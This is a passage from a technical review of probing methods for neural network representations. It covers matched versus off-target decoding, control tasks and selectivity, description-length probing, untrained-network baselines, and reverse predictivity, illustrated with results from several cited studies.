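The full method produces a clear gap, and the decoder's reconstructions of digits 0 to 4 from the bottom half are almost the same whatever the input. Without routing or penalties, both groups of digits are about equally easy to reconstruct, so the gap isn't caused by 0 to 4 being harder to reconstruct.

Routing without penalties gives an off-target error of 0.32, the same as the full method. But its matched error is also 0.32, so the separate decoder can't reconstruct any of the digits properly from the bottom half. Without the matched error, the off-target error would suggest that this half had lost its information about 0 to 4 and that the division had worked.

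The last two rows concern autoencoders trained without digits 0 to 4. Their codes still allowed good reconstructions of those digits when there was no penalty, presumably because handwritten digits are made of similar strokes, but not when the L1 penalty was added. Keeping a kind of example away from part of a network is therefore not enough to keep information about it out. Training must also push the network to discard information it doesn't use. The L1 row also shows that such a code can be produced without gradient routing, although routing lets one network handle all ten digits.

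Cloud and colleagues concluded that they had removed most of the information about digits 0 to 4 from the bottom half. They obtained similar numbers for most other ways of dividing the digits. They acknowledged that such a separation is "unnatural" for handwritten digits and requires heavy regularisation, and that the reconstructions differed less strikingly under other settings. Their experiment is good evidence that matched and off-target decoding can detect a division when one exists, but not that networks divide their codes this way on their own.

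### Subspaces for frequency bands

DecVAE, a speech network by Ziogas and colleagues, uses signal processing to split the input sound into frequency components. A shared encoder then gives each component its own subspace, and one further subspace represents the whole sound. Training uses no labels for vowels or speakers, so the researchers had to test whether the subspaces specialised in either.

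They predicted each variable from one subspace at a time, exchanged subspaces between slices of speech, and measured how much removing a subspace worsened prediction from the whole representation. On the artificial speech, all three tests gave the pattern they expected from the resonant frequencies. The subspaces for the two lower components were better for predicting the vowel, and the subspace for the highest component was better for predicting the speaker. Removing the subspace for the highest component lowered balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) by 0.12 for the speaker but only 0.02 for the vowel.

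However, the subspace for the undivided sound carried most of the vowel information. The division holds only among the component subspaces, so it would be false to claim that the lower components alone carry the vowel.

Any division of a representation will produce some differences between the parts, so Ziogas and colleagues compared the selectivity of their subspaces with that of 20 random divisions. In the prediction test, the real subspaces were more selective than the random groups with all four methods of splitting the sound. In the removal test, this was true of every method except empirical mode decomposition, which tends to mix frequencies between components.

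They also compared networks trained from different random starting points, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.28 to 0.77 for the same subspace in two networks and 0.01 to 0.19 for different subspaces, so the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The evidence from real speech is more limited. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, the subspace for the highest frequencies scored 0.34 for predicting the speaker, and no other subspace scored above 0.14. Its selectivity was 0.45, compared with at most 0.10 for random groups. But phonemes, the individual speech sounds, were barely decodable from any subspace, or even from the whole representation, which scored 0.07. Because only the speaker column of the decoding matrix contains a usable score, the results show that information about the speaker is concentrated in one subspace, but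 not that the network separates who is speaking from what they are saying.

Ziogas and colleagues also looked for conditions where the division should fail. They simulated signals with two variables, a time lag and a gain, that affect the whole frequency spectrum rather than particular bands. Whether they split these signals into two components or six, the subspaces were no more selective than random groups, and most of the information was in the subspace for the undivided signal. When they split the artificial speech into two components instead of three, selectivity fell below that of the random groups in the removal and exchange tests.

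They concluded that the subspaces represent frequency bands, and specialise in a variable only to the extent that the variable occupies a band. The comparison with random groups rules out the possibility that any division of the coordinates would have done as well. The comparison doesn't establish how much the encoder's training contributed, because splitting the sound into components already separates much of the information. An encoder with random weights, given the same components, might show part of the same pattern.

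### Position and content in vision transformers

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a division that researchers calculate after training. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. That vector may carry information both about where the patch is and about what it shows. To separate the two, the method writes the vector for position p in image x as a sum:

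f_p(x) = m + a_p + c_p(x)

Here m is the mean vector over all images and positions, and a_p is the mean vector at position p minus m. The remainder, c_p(x), is the content part. The researchers computed these terms from 5,000 photographs for two networks, one trained on labelled images and the other, DINOv2, trained without labels.

They then trained linear probes to predict a patch's position. Probes trained on the full vectors were nearly perfect in the early layers of both networks, but their accuracy fell to about 20 per cent in the deepest layers. Probes trained on the content part were at chance in every layer. The researchers took this as confirmation that the method separates position from content without leakage. Because the probes could read position from the full vectors, the results rule out one alternative explanation, that the probes were too weak to read position at all.

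But the probe was certain to fail on the content part, because subtracting the mean at each position makes that part average zero at every position. A linear probe computes Wc + b, so its average output for patches at position p is W·0 + b = b, whatever p is. No choice of W makes the average output favour the correct position, and the best-fitting probe gives the same output for every input. Apart from sampling error, this would also happen with random weights or any other set of vectors.

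The content part may still carry information about position in another form. Suppose it is a single number, always 1 or −1 at one position and 2 or −2 at another. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe performs at chance, but the number's absolute value always reveals the position. In photographs, patches near the edge might vary less than patches in the middle.

Unlike computing the chunks in the other studies, computing the content part requires knowing the patch's position in order to subtract the right mean. Position, the probe's target, therefore helps define the part that is supposed to lack it. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* presents the probe result as a sanity check, and it works as one, since a score above chance would have revealed a mistake in the calculation.

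The scores from the full vectors are more informative about the networks. Position remained much easier to decode from the middle layers of DINOv2 than from those of the network trained on labels, and the calculation did not guarantee that difference.

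## Does the probe read the structure or learn it by itself?

A probe that predicts a variable may be reading a value the network has computed, or it may be computing the value itself from rawer information in the chunk. Take part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Suppose a chunk records only which word is present, with one coordinate per word that is 1 for that word and 0 for all others. A linear probe can learn a separate weight for each word, so that "cat" gives noun and "eat" gives verb. It will score well on held-out sentences because the same words recur there, even though the network has not sorted words into nouns and verbs and the probe has learned that mapping itself.

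### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise a tag for each word. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it fixed wherever the word appears. If "cat" is assigned "adverb", every "cat" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

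They probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

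All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on arbitrary ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Linear probes are safer, but even the rank-10 version learned most of the arbitrary tags. Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise, so it doesn't show how much the probe memorised when trained on the real labels.

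Control accuracy also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.5 per cent on a control task for a method that had seemed to learn little by itself in other tests. The paper questions the assumption that the representation cannot help with learning random labels. A vector that clearly identifies the word makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn. This matters when the vectors come from different chunks.

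### Can a network add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the choice between reading and learning is a false one. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a target variable T, an input S and a representation R computed from S, the data-processing inequality states that

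I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Processing a sentence can't add information about the probe's target, such as the sentence's grammar. If a language model always produces different vectors for different sentences, the vectors determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. An ideal probe would find all of that information, whether or not the network had organised it.

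They also objected to treating memorisation as a fault. Knowing a language includes knowing individual words, and a measure that gives probes a higher score for memorising poorly will underestimate that knowledge.

If every input produces a slightly different vector in the off-target chunk, that vector identifies the input, and an ideal probe would score as well on this chunk as on the matched chunk. A gap between linear probes would then reflect how easily the information can be extracted, not how much each chunk contains. This doesn't hold if something, such as missing connections, keeps part of the input from reaching a chunk.

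Limited training data can affect how much a probe extracts, as Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows. They compared BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because the word can in principle be identified from them. But large nonlinear probes extracted more from BERT than from fastText in only five of eleven languages. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

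### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such measure. The description length is the number of bits that a sender who knows the labels needs to transmit them to a receiver who has only the representations. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8.

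The receiver doesn't start out with a trained probe, so the cost of learning one must count as well. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

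where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next. A pattern that the probe picks up from a few examples produces a short code. One that takes many examples to learn produces a long code, even if the final accuracy is the same.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo's context-independent word vectors, using a probe with two hidden layers. The probe scored 93.7 per cent on the real tags and 96.3 per cent on the control tags, so its selectivity was negative. The description length, measured with an online code, was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the control tags. The real tags were therefore far easier to learn, even though the probe was less accurate on them. Across ten probe configurations, accuracy ranked the real and control tags in the wrong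 order in eight, and description length did so in none.

A decoding matrix could contain description lengths instead of accuracies, with the gap in each column defined as the off-target length minus the matched length. This would reveal a difference between two chunks when probes reach high accuracy on both but need many more training examples for one than for the other.

### What cancels in the gap

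An off-target probe already controls for much of a probe's capacity. If two linear probes predict the same variable from equally wide chunks, with the same examples and ridge penalty, they have the same number of weights and the same opportunity to memorise. Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever this adds equally to both.

Pimentel and colleagues derive a more exact version for scores measured in bits. A probe's estimate of the information in a representation falls short of the true value by an amount E, which depends on how badly the probe fits. Applied to two chunks, their result is

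true gap = measured gap + (E for the matched chunk − E for the off-target chunk)

The errors cancel if both probes fit equally well, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) makes the same point about probes and their controls. But equal fit is an assumption, and giving both probes the same number of weights doesn't guarantee it.

The cancellation fails when one chunk holds more raw information about the target. Suppose the chunks are the vectors at two neighbouring words and the target is the first word's part of speech. The vector at the first word identifies that word, while the vector at the second may not. Both probes can learn which part of speech goes with each word, but the off-target probe may not be able to tell which word it is classifying. The gap between the probes could therefore be large even if the network had learned nothing about parts of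 speech. Li and colleagues' beaker experiment has the same problem, because the matched words state what each beaker contained at the start.

Hewitt and Liang found a milder case when they compared ELMo's two contextual layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech slightly better. But control accuracy was also 6 points higher on the first layer, so the second had the higher selectivity, 31.4 compared with 26.0. They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input words, which makes the words easier to identify.

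That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the second layer is better. An advantage of 6 points on arbitrary tags does not necessarily give 6 points on real ones. Using a nonlinear probe, Voita and Titov obtained a shorter code for the real tags from the first layer (96,000 bits) than from the second (115,000). Because the measures conflict, it is safest to treat a difference of 0.6 points in accuracy as weak evidence about either layer.

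For chunks, a direct check is to compute a second decoding matrix on a control task. Suppose the matched and off-target scores are 0.90 and 0.60 on the real labels, and 0.75 and 0.45 on the control labels. Both gaps are 0.30, so easier access to the words could explain the entire real gap. If both control scores were 0.45, the words would be equally accessible from the two chunks, and the real gap would need another explanation.

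The problem largely disappears for targets that a linear probe can't compute from the raw input. One example is parity, which is whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s. No weighted sum of the bits can determine it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, but accuracy stayed at 50 per cent when the labels were taken from other sequences. The network must therefore have done at least the nonlinear part of the calculation. Finding out whether it learned to do so in training requires testing an untrained network.

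### Four controls compared

Researchers also use two simpler controls. They may shuffle the labels among the examples and train the probe again, or they may train a classifier on the input text alone, without the network. Each control excludes a different explanation of a high matched score:

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score comes from label frequencies or from the way researchers fit and select probes | The probe relies on the wording of the input |
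| Control task | The probe could do as well by memorising a label for each word | The probe has learned a more general rule from raw input |
| Surface-text baseline | Simple features of the text predict the target as well | The chunk holds raw text in a form that is easier to learn from |
| Off-target chunk | Any comparable part of the network would do as well | The matched chunk holds more raw input about the target |

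Shuffling is easy to confuse with a control task because both use random labels. In a control task, each word keeps the same random label, so a probe that memorises words can succeed on held-out sentences. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so a probe should do no better on held-out examples than guessing from the label frequencies, however much it can memorise. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which fits either procedure.

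*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites Hewitt and Liang but gives each test question its own random answer letter. If no question appears in both the training and the test data, any probe's expected control accuracy is at chance. The reported selectivity is then accuracy above chance. It is above 25 points at one position in the model's input and below 10 at another, and this contrast is the more informative result.

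A proper control task must be built around whatever recurs between training and test data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took vectors from language models' written reasoning and inserted them into runs in which the models had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted which vectors would produce the right answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in one model and 0.80 in another. They tested each probe only on questions that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by recognising a particular piece of reasoning. But every piece of reasoning has early and late positions, and a probe might learn which positions tend to succeed. A suitable control task for these probes would therefore give each position a fixed random label.

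Shuffling is still useful for finding faults in the procedure. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained nonlinear probes to predict the typical colour of an object from the activity of six language models. The right colour was among the probe's ten best guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but with shuffled labels the figure was 88 to 99 per cent. There are so few common colours that a probe can usually include the right one just by listing them.

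Repeated shuffles also show how much a score varies by chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes probes that predict diagnoses from networks trained on recordings of brain activity. One probe distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.670. The average over 100 shuffles was 0.517, but about one shuffle in ten scored as high as the real labels.

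Passing a shuffle test does not show whether a probe relies on surface wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a classifier that saw only the words of 400 prompts, without their order, and predicted their labels with an AUROC of 0.993. With shuffled labels it scored 0.515, so it passed the test easily without access to any network. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns detecting whether a model has trained on test questions, therefore requires both random labels and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences as controls.

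*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) shows how much a probe's apparent success depends on the baseline. Its linear probes used the activity of Llama-3.2-3B to identify which of ten emotions a short text described. The probe on layer 11 was 63.6 per cent accurate. Chance was 10 per cent, but a classifier that used only the frequencies of words in the text reached 54.6 per cent. The probe therefore beat chance by about 54 points but the word-frequency classifier by only 9. The 9-point gap is the better estimate of what the model adds to the words themselves, though some of it may come simply from information in the model about which words have similar meanings.

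A surface baseline can only control for cues in the text it is given. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for factors that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. The probes beat a shuffled-label baseline in all five models, and at most layers of the three larger ones they also beat a classifier trained on short strings of characters from the scenario. But the researchers probed the models after the models had written out their reasoning, and the classifier was given only the scenario, so the probes may have been picking up words such as "deliberately" from that reasoning.

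Testing on new wording is more demanding than comparing two scores on the same wording. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ morally by a word or two, such as lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. A classifier based on single words reached an accuracy of 0.63 on these pairs. Probes were then trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The probes still transferred, though memorizing those words would have helped little. The same test would strengthen the evidence from a matched score whenever the matched chunk includes the words that give the answer away.

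## Can a chunk be readable without having learned the structure?

None of these controls shows whether training made the variable readable. A network with random weights still transforms its input, and a linear probe may read the variable from its activations as easily as from a trained network's. To check this, researchers compute an untrained baseline by repeating the whole probing procedure on the same architecture with random weights, using the same inputs, labels and data split.

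### What untrained networks already provide

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step. Linear probes on its 256-number representation predicted molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586. An untrained copy scored 0.581 on drug-likeness and came within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. The paper tested only one set of random weights, but a difference of 0.005 strongly suggests that training added little to what a linear probe could decode about drug-likeness. Training clearly did affect the network's output, because only the trained network generates drug-like molecules that chemists could make. But the probed properties all follow from the atoms and bonds in the input, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a linear probe to predict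 them nearly as well.

An untrained network can also show the same differences between scores as a trained one. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, compared three copies of a network for brain scans. One was trained on about 41,000 brain scans, one was trained on CT scans, and one had random weights. Probes predicted which of six research sites had made a scan, along with the person's age, sex and autism diagnosis. At the network's last stage, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, site scored 0.948 and 0.926 in the trained copies and 0.956 in the untrained one. No other variable scored above 0.43 at any stage. The raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, gave almost the same pattern, with scores of 0.95 for site, 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age. A researcher who had probed only the trained copies might have concluded that they had learned to specialise in site.

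Rahbar's results also show a gap between chunks, if each of the network's five stages counts as a chunk. Probes predicted age with an R² of 0.36 to 0.43 at the middle stage but only 0.02 to 0.13 at the last. Those ranges include the untrained copy of the network, so the architecture alone was enough to make age easier to read at one stage than at another.

In other cases training adds much more. In *Sparse Methods for Vector Embeddings of TPC Data*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2025) used probes to sort particle tracks into three classes. Accuracy was 0.97 with a trained network, 0.85 with an untrained one and 0.33 for always guessing the same class, so most of the improvement over guessing required no training. When they counted tracks in data from a different detector, the figures were 0.74, 0.58 and 0.48. The improvement over guessing was smaller there, but training accounted for more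 than half of it.

Early studies found that untrained language networks can score well on probes. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reports very good probe scores for an untrained sentence encoder. It attributes them to the encoder's pretrained word vectors and to the random matrix that multiplies those vectors at each step, which leaves a trace of word order. In *No Training Required* (2019), random encoders that read words in sequence did much better on many probing tasks than a random encoder that ignores order. None of these encoders had been trained, so the difference came from their architecture.

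Training can even make a variable harder to read. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) found that trained networks were better than untrained ones at predicting a word's grammatical category, but every trained network was worse at predicting which word it was. So even when a variable is easier to read from an untrained network, training may have replaced raw information about the input with something more abstract.

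Later work on transformers found a similar dependence on word identity. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes on random models did better than always guessing the most frequent answer but far worse than probes on trained models, and they relied mostly on which word was present. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features in the raw coordinates of three language models gave scores of 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained copies, with chance at 0.5. The paper attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input word vectors, which survive multiplication by random matrices.

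The researcher also has to decide which weights to randomise. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced only the layers above them with random matrices. That baseline isolates what the upper layers learned, whereas randomising all the weights measures the effect of training as a whole. They also found that description length separates trained from random networks much more clearly than accuracy does.

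### Why random features can be enough

A weighted sum of enough arbitrary functions can approximate almost any smooth function. Kutluozen and colleagues apply this classical result to probes. Let ψ(x; ω) be a function of the input x with random parameters ω, such as a wave with a random frequency and offset. A random representation consists of d such functions:

h(x) = (1/√d) · (ψ(x; ω₁), …, ψ(x; ω_d))

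Suppose that each of k target variables is a weighted average over all the functions that could have been drawn:

zⱼ(x) = E[βⱼ(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

The average square of the weights βⱼ is at most R², and no function exceeds K in absolute value. (This R is a measure of difficulty and has nothing to do with the probe score R².) Their Proposition 1 states that if

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a linear probe W whose average squared error E‖Wh(x) − z(x)‖² is at most ε.

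In the proof, the d random functions are a sample from all possible ones, so a weighted average over them approximates the weighted average over all the functions. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d for each variable, or kK²R²/d summed over all k variables. The chance that this total exceeds ε is at most its expected value divided by ε, and setting that ratio to δ gives the bound.

The bound is 4,000 random features for two variables with K and R both 1, an error of 0.01 and a 95 per cent guarantee, though fewer are often enough. R is larger for variables that change abruptly with small changes in the input, and doubling R quadruples the bound. The proposition guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so training a probe on few examples may still fail to find them.

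Kutluozen and colleagues tested the argument in the small networks whose representations they also predicted from the variables. Two variables between −1 and 1 determined the values of 256 random cosine waves, which were the networks' input. When the networks had random weights, the probe's R² rose steadily with network width and came close to 1 at a width of about 100. The simulation is biased towards the argument, though, because the cosine waves are themselves a rich set of random features.

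The results for photographs and drawings are less favourable. The researchers generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and probed the image transformer DINOv3 for the 12 coordinates that give their positions. Probes on the 768-number vector that summarises the image had an average R² of 0.88 with trained weights and 0.33 with random ones. Most of that difference came from using the same ridge penalty for both networks, which affected the untrained one more because its activity varied much less. When they tuned the penalty for each network, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66.

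The 768 random features scored below the trained network, but still high enough that many readers would take the result as evidence of learning. The untrained network did worst on the animals, which are small. In a simpler set of images, each showing one cartoon face, it matched the trained network on the face's position, size and skin colour, with an R² above 0.85. On the shape of the eyes and mouth, it mostly scored near zero, while the trained network reached 0.67 to 0.99. This is likely because a large object changes many pixels at once, so information about its position remains after almost any transformation.

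The positions were already easy to read from the raw images, which qualifies even the trained model's remaining advantage. A linear probe on the cartoon scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than a probe on either version of DINOv3. Training therefore preserved information about position that random layers partly lost, rather than making it newly readable.

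### An untrained network can show a gap too

The untrained baseline matters most when the architecture sends different inputs to different chunks. In Béna and Goodman's modules, random weights were enough to produce a high matched score. The same wiring can also keep the off-target score low, as the calculation below shows. Its numbers are derived from the design of such a network, not from an experiment.

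A hypothetical example has two modules of 100 units each. Module 1 receives an input that contains x, and module 2 receives one that contains s. x and s are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Random connections also carry a weaker copy of each input to the other module. In this example, each unit in module 1 contains x with a random sign, s/4 with another random sign, and unrelated variation with a variance of 25. The two sign patterns are uncorrelated across the units.

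To read x, a linear probe flips the signs of some units so that x has the same sign in all of them, then adds them up. The sum contains 100x, with a variance of 10,000, and unrelated variation with a variance of 2,500, while the copies of s cancel. The R² is 10,000/12,500 = 0.8. To read s, the probe lines up the signs of s instead. The sum contains 25s, with a variance of 625, and the same amount of unrelated variation, so the R² is 625/3,125 = 0.2. In module 2, the R² is 0.8 for s and 0.2 for x. The decoding matrix therefore has a clear diagonal, with gaps of 0.60 between matched and off-target decoding, even though no weight has changed since the network was created.

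Now suppose that researchers train two such networks, P and Q, and obtain these scores:

| | Matched | Off-target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Trained network P | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Trained network Q | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Network P beats the untrained baseline on the matched score, but training made both variables easier to read and left the gap as it was. Network Q doesn't beat the baseline on the matched score at all, yet training removed most of the other module's information and widened the gap. A baseline for the matched score alone, like the one Li and colleagues computed for their beakers, would credit P with a learned division and miss the one in Q. Researchers therefore have to run the untrained network through the whole decoding matrix and compare the gaps:

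learned part of the gap = trained gap − untrained gap

This subtraction is only a rough guide when scores are near their limits. If the untrained matched score is already 0.98, training can hardly raise it.

A gap can be real even if the untrained network also has it. In the example, module 1 does contain more information about x than about s, and that is enough for someone who only wants to locate the information. But the gap doesn't show that the network learned to divide the information this way.

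The baseline needs repeating, because a single set of random weights or a single data split can mislead. Rahbar made 30 comparisons between trained and untrained copies on age, sex and diagnosis. With one split, training seemed to help by at least 0.05 in five of them, and the largest advantage was 0.241 against 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that advantage shrank to 0.023, and only one of the 30 comparisons still favoured training by at least 0.05.

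A S and colleagues compared matched and off-target effects in SynFlowNet, but without an untrained network as a baseline. They rewrote the network's representations as combinations of 1,024 features, only about 64 of which were active for a typical molecule. They then erased one feature at a time and measured how much each property's probe worsened. In the clearest cases, the probe for the property tied to the erased feature worsened 8 to 23 times as much as the other probes did on average. However, the features came only from the trained network, and the researchers acknowledge that an untrained one might yield the same features.

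### Predicting the chunk from the variables

Even when a probe scores higher on a trained network than on its untrained copy, the trained network may carry the variable only faintly. The variable might account for most of the chunk's activity, or it might be one of thousands that a weighted sum can extract. The probe's score can be the same in both cases, because the probe can multiply a faint signal by a large weight.

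Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they compared image networks with brains. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) reversed the usual test by predicting the activity of image networks from neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The paper reports that networks explaining about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from the neurons. Prediction between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the units shared with the brain were better at predicting human behaviour.

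In their own reverse regression, Kutluozen and colleagues put the target variables z in the place of the neurons and the chunk h in the place of the image network:

ĥ = Vz + c

R²_rev = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of h. To see what this score measures, write the chunk as

h = Az + μ + e

Here Az is the part that changes linearly with the variables, μ is a constant and e is everything else, which is uncorrelated with z. The best choice for V is A, because no linear function of z predicts anything about e. The prediction error is then e itself. Since Az and e are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of h, and so

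R²_rev = Var(Az) / (Var(Az) + Var(e))

with each variance summed over all coordinates. Reverse predictivity is thus the share of the chunk's variance that follows the variables. Suppose a chunk has 200 coordinates with equal variance, two of which are copies of the target variables and 198 of which are unrelated to them. A probe reads both variables perfectly, but R²_rev is 2/200, or 0.01.

Two variables could never account for all the variance of such a chunk, so the score needs a ceiling. As the variables change, Az moves the chunk along at most r directions, where r is the number of variables that are not linear combinations of the others. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the chunk varies most. If their variances, from largest to smallest, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, no set of r directions can hold more than the first r of them, which gives

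R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

If a chunk has component variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and there are two variables, the ceiling is 0.8. An R²_rev of 0.4 would then be half that ceiling.

On the cartoon scenes, R²_rev was 0.18 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained one. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network reached 35 per cent of its ceiling and the untrained network 5 per cent. The relative gap is much larger than in ordinary probing, where the trained network's score was only about 1.4 times as high as the untrained one's once the penalty was tuned. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance barely changed the result. Training made position a much larger part of the representation, but more than 80 per cent of the variance still had no linear relation to position.

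The same calculation can distinguish chunks that ordinary probes cannot. Suppose chunk 1 has two coordinates, 10x and s, where x and s are independent and each has a variance of 1. Probes read both variables perfectly, so the row gap is zero. But when the chunk is predicted from the variables, x accounts for 100/101 of its variance and s for 1/101. This counts as a division if the claim is that the chunk is mainly about x, but not if the claim is that it lacks s, since a later layer could amplify the small s coordinate.

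### Leading directions and new conditions

A second metric, spectral concentration, measures how much the variables shape the directions along which the representation varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues keep the r leading principal components, rescale each to a variance of 1 and compute reverse predictivity on the result. This gives the share of a leading component's variance that the variables linearly explain, averaged over the r components. In the chunk with component variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1, R²_rev is 0.5 if the variables fully explain only the first component and 0.3 if they fully explain only the second. Spectral concentration with r = 2 is 0.5 in both cases, because rescaling gives the leading components equal weight.

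For the cartoon scenes, the measure was 0.26 with trained weights and 0.03 with random ones. The trained network's 17 leading components held 90 per cent of the variance that the positions could predict, while the untrained networks needed 55 to 59 components to hold the same share. The measure doesn't always separate trained from untrained networks so well. In the simulation with two variables, it rose to 0.71 in untrained networks with a width of 1,024.

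The researchers also tested whether a probe still works under new conditions. They drew each layout of people and animals in two styles, one set underwater and one in the Wild West, trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. The score was the correlation between predicted and true positions, which ignores errors of scale and offset. These probes used the average of the vectors for all image patches:

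| | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Untrained | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Both networks lost accuracy, but the trained network's advantage stayed at about 0.4. Kutluozen and colleagues regard this as the strongest sign that training produced directions for position that don't depend on style. The result holds for DINOv3 but not for every network. In CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, the correlations across styles on a single summary vector were 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones. In ResNet-50, the untrained version transferred better (0.46 versus 0.27).

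Correlation also overstates the trained DINOv3's performance. Even after the researchers corrected the scale of the predictions on part of the new style, the R² for its summary vector was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Researchers could apply the same test to a decoding matrix by training every probe in one condition and scoring it in another. If only the matched scores stay high, the gap between matched and off-target scores is less likely to depend on quirks of one dataset.

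### What these measures undervalue

Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration give higher scores to variables that are linear and account for a lot of variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that this puts three kinds of encoding at a disadvantage, including sparse features and variables on low-variance directions. A sparse feature is active on few inputs, so it has little variance. For example, a coordinate that is 1 for one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that is 1 half the time. A variable on a low-variance direction also scores low, even if the network represents it precisely.

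Curvature can also produce a low score. Suppose a chunk contains only the cosine and sine of an angle θ, which is equally likely to take any value from −π to π. The angle completely determines the chunk, yet a linear function of θ accounts for only 3/π², or about 30 per cent, of its variance. A low score therefore rules out only the possibility that the variables linearly explain most of the representation's variance.

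High scores can also mislead. On 3D Shapes, which contains simple images of single objects, R²_rev was 0.11 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.67 for the untrained one, although probes read the variables equally well from both. The raw pixels scored 0.84. In such images, position, size and colour account for most of the differences between pixels, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves those differences. The comparison also depends on how researchers choose and encode the variables. When they replaced the sine and cosine of each cyclic variable with a single number and added the object's shape as another number, the trained network scored slightly higher. Reverse predictivity therefore needs its own untrained baseline and a fixed list of variables.

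### Encoding probes

When a representation carries several variables, predicting it in reverse can also show what each one adds to the others. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call their version an encoding probe. They predict a network's activity from a full set of features with ridge regression, remove one group of features and fit the regression again. If U is the share of variance that remains unexplained, the contribution of group g is

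U(all features except g) − U(all features)

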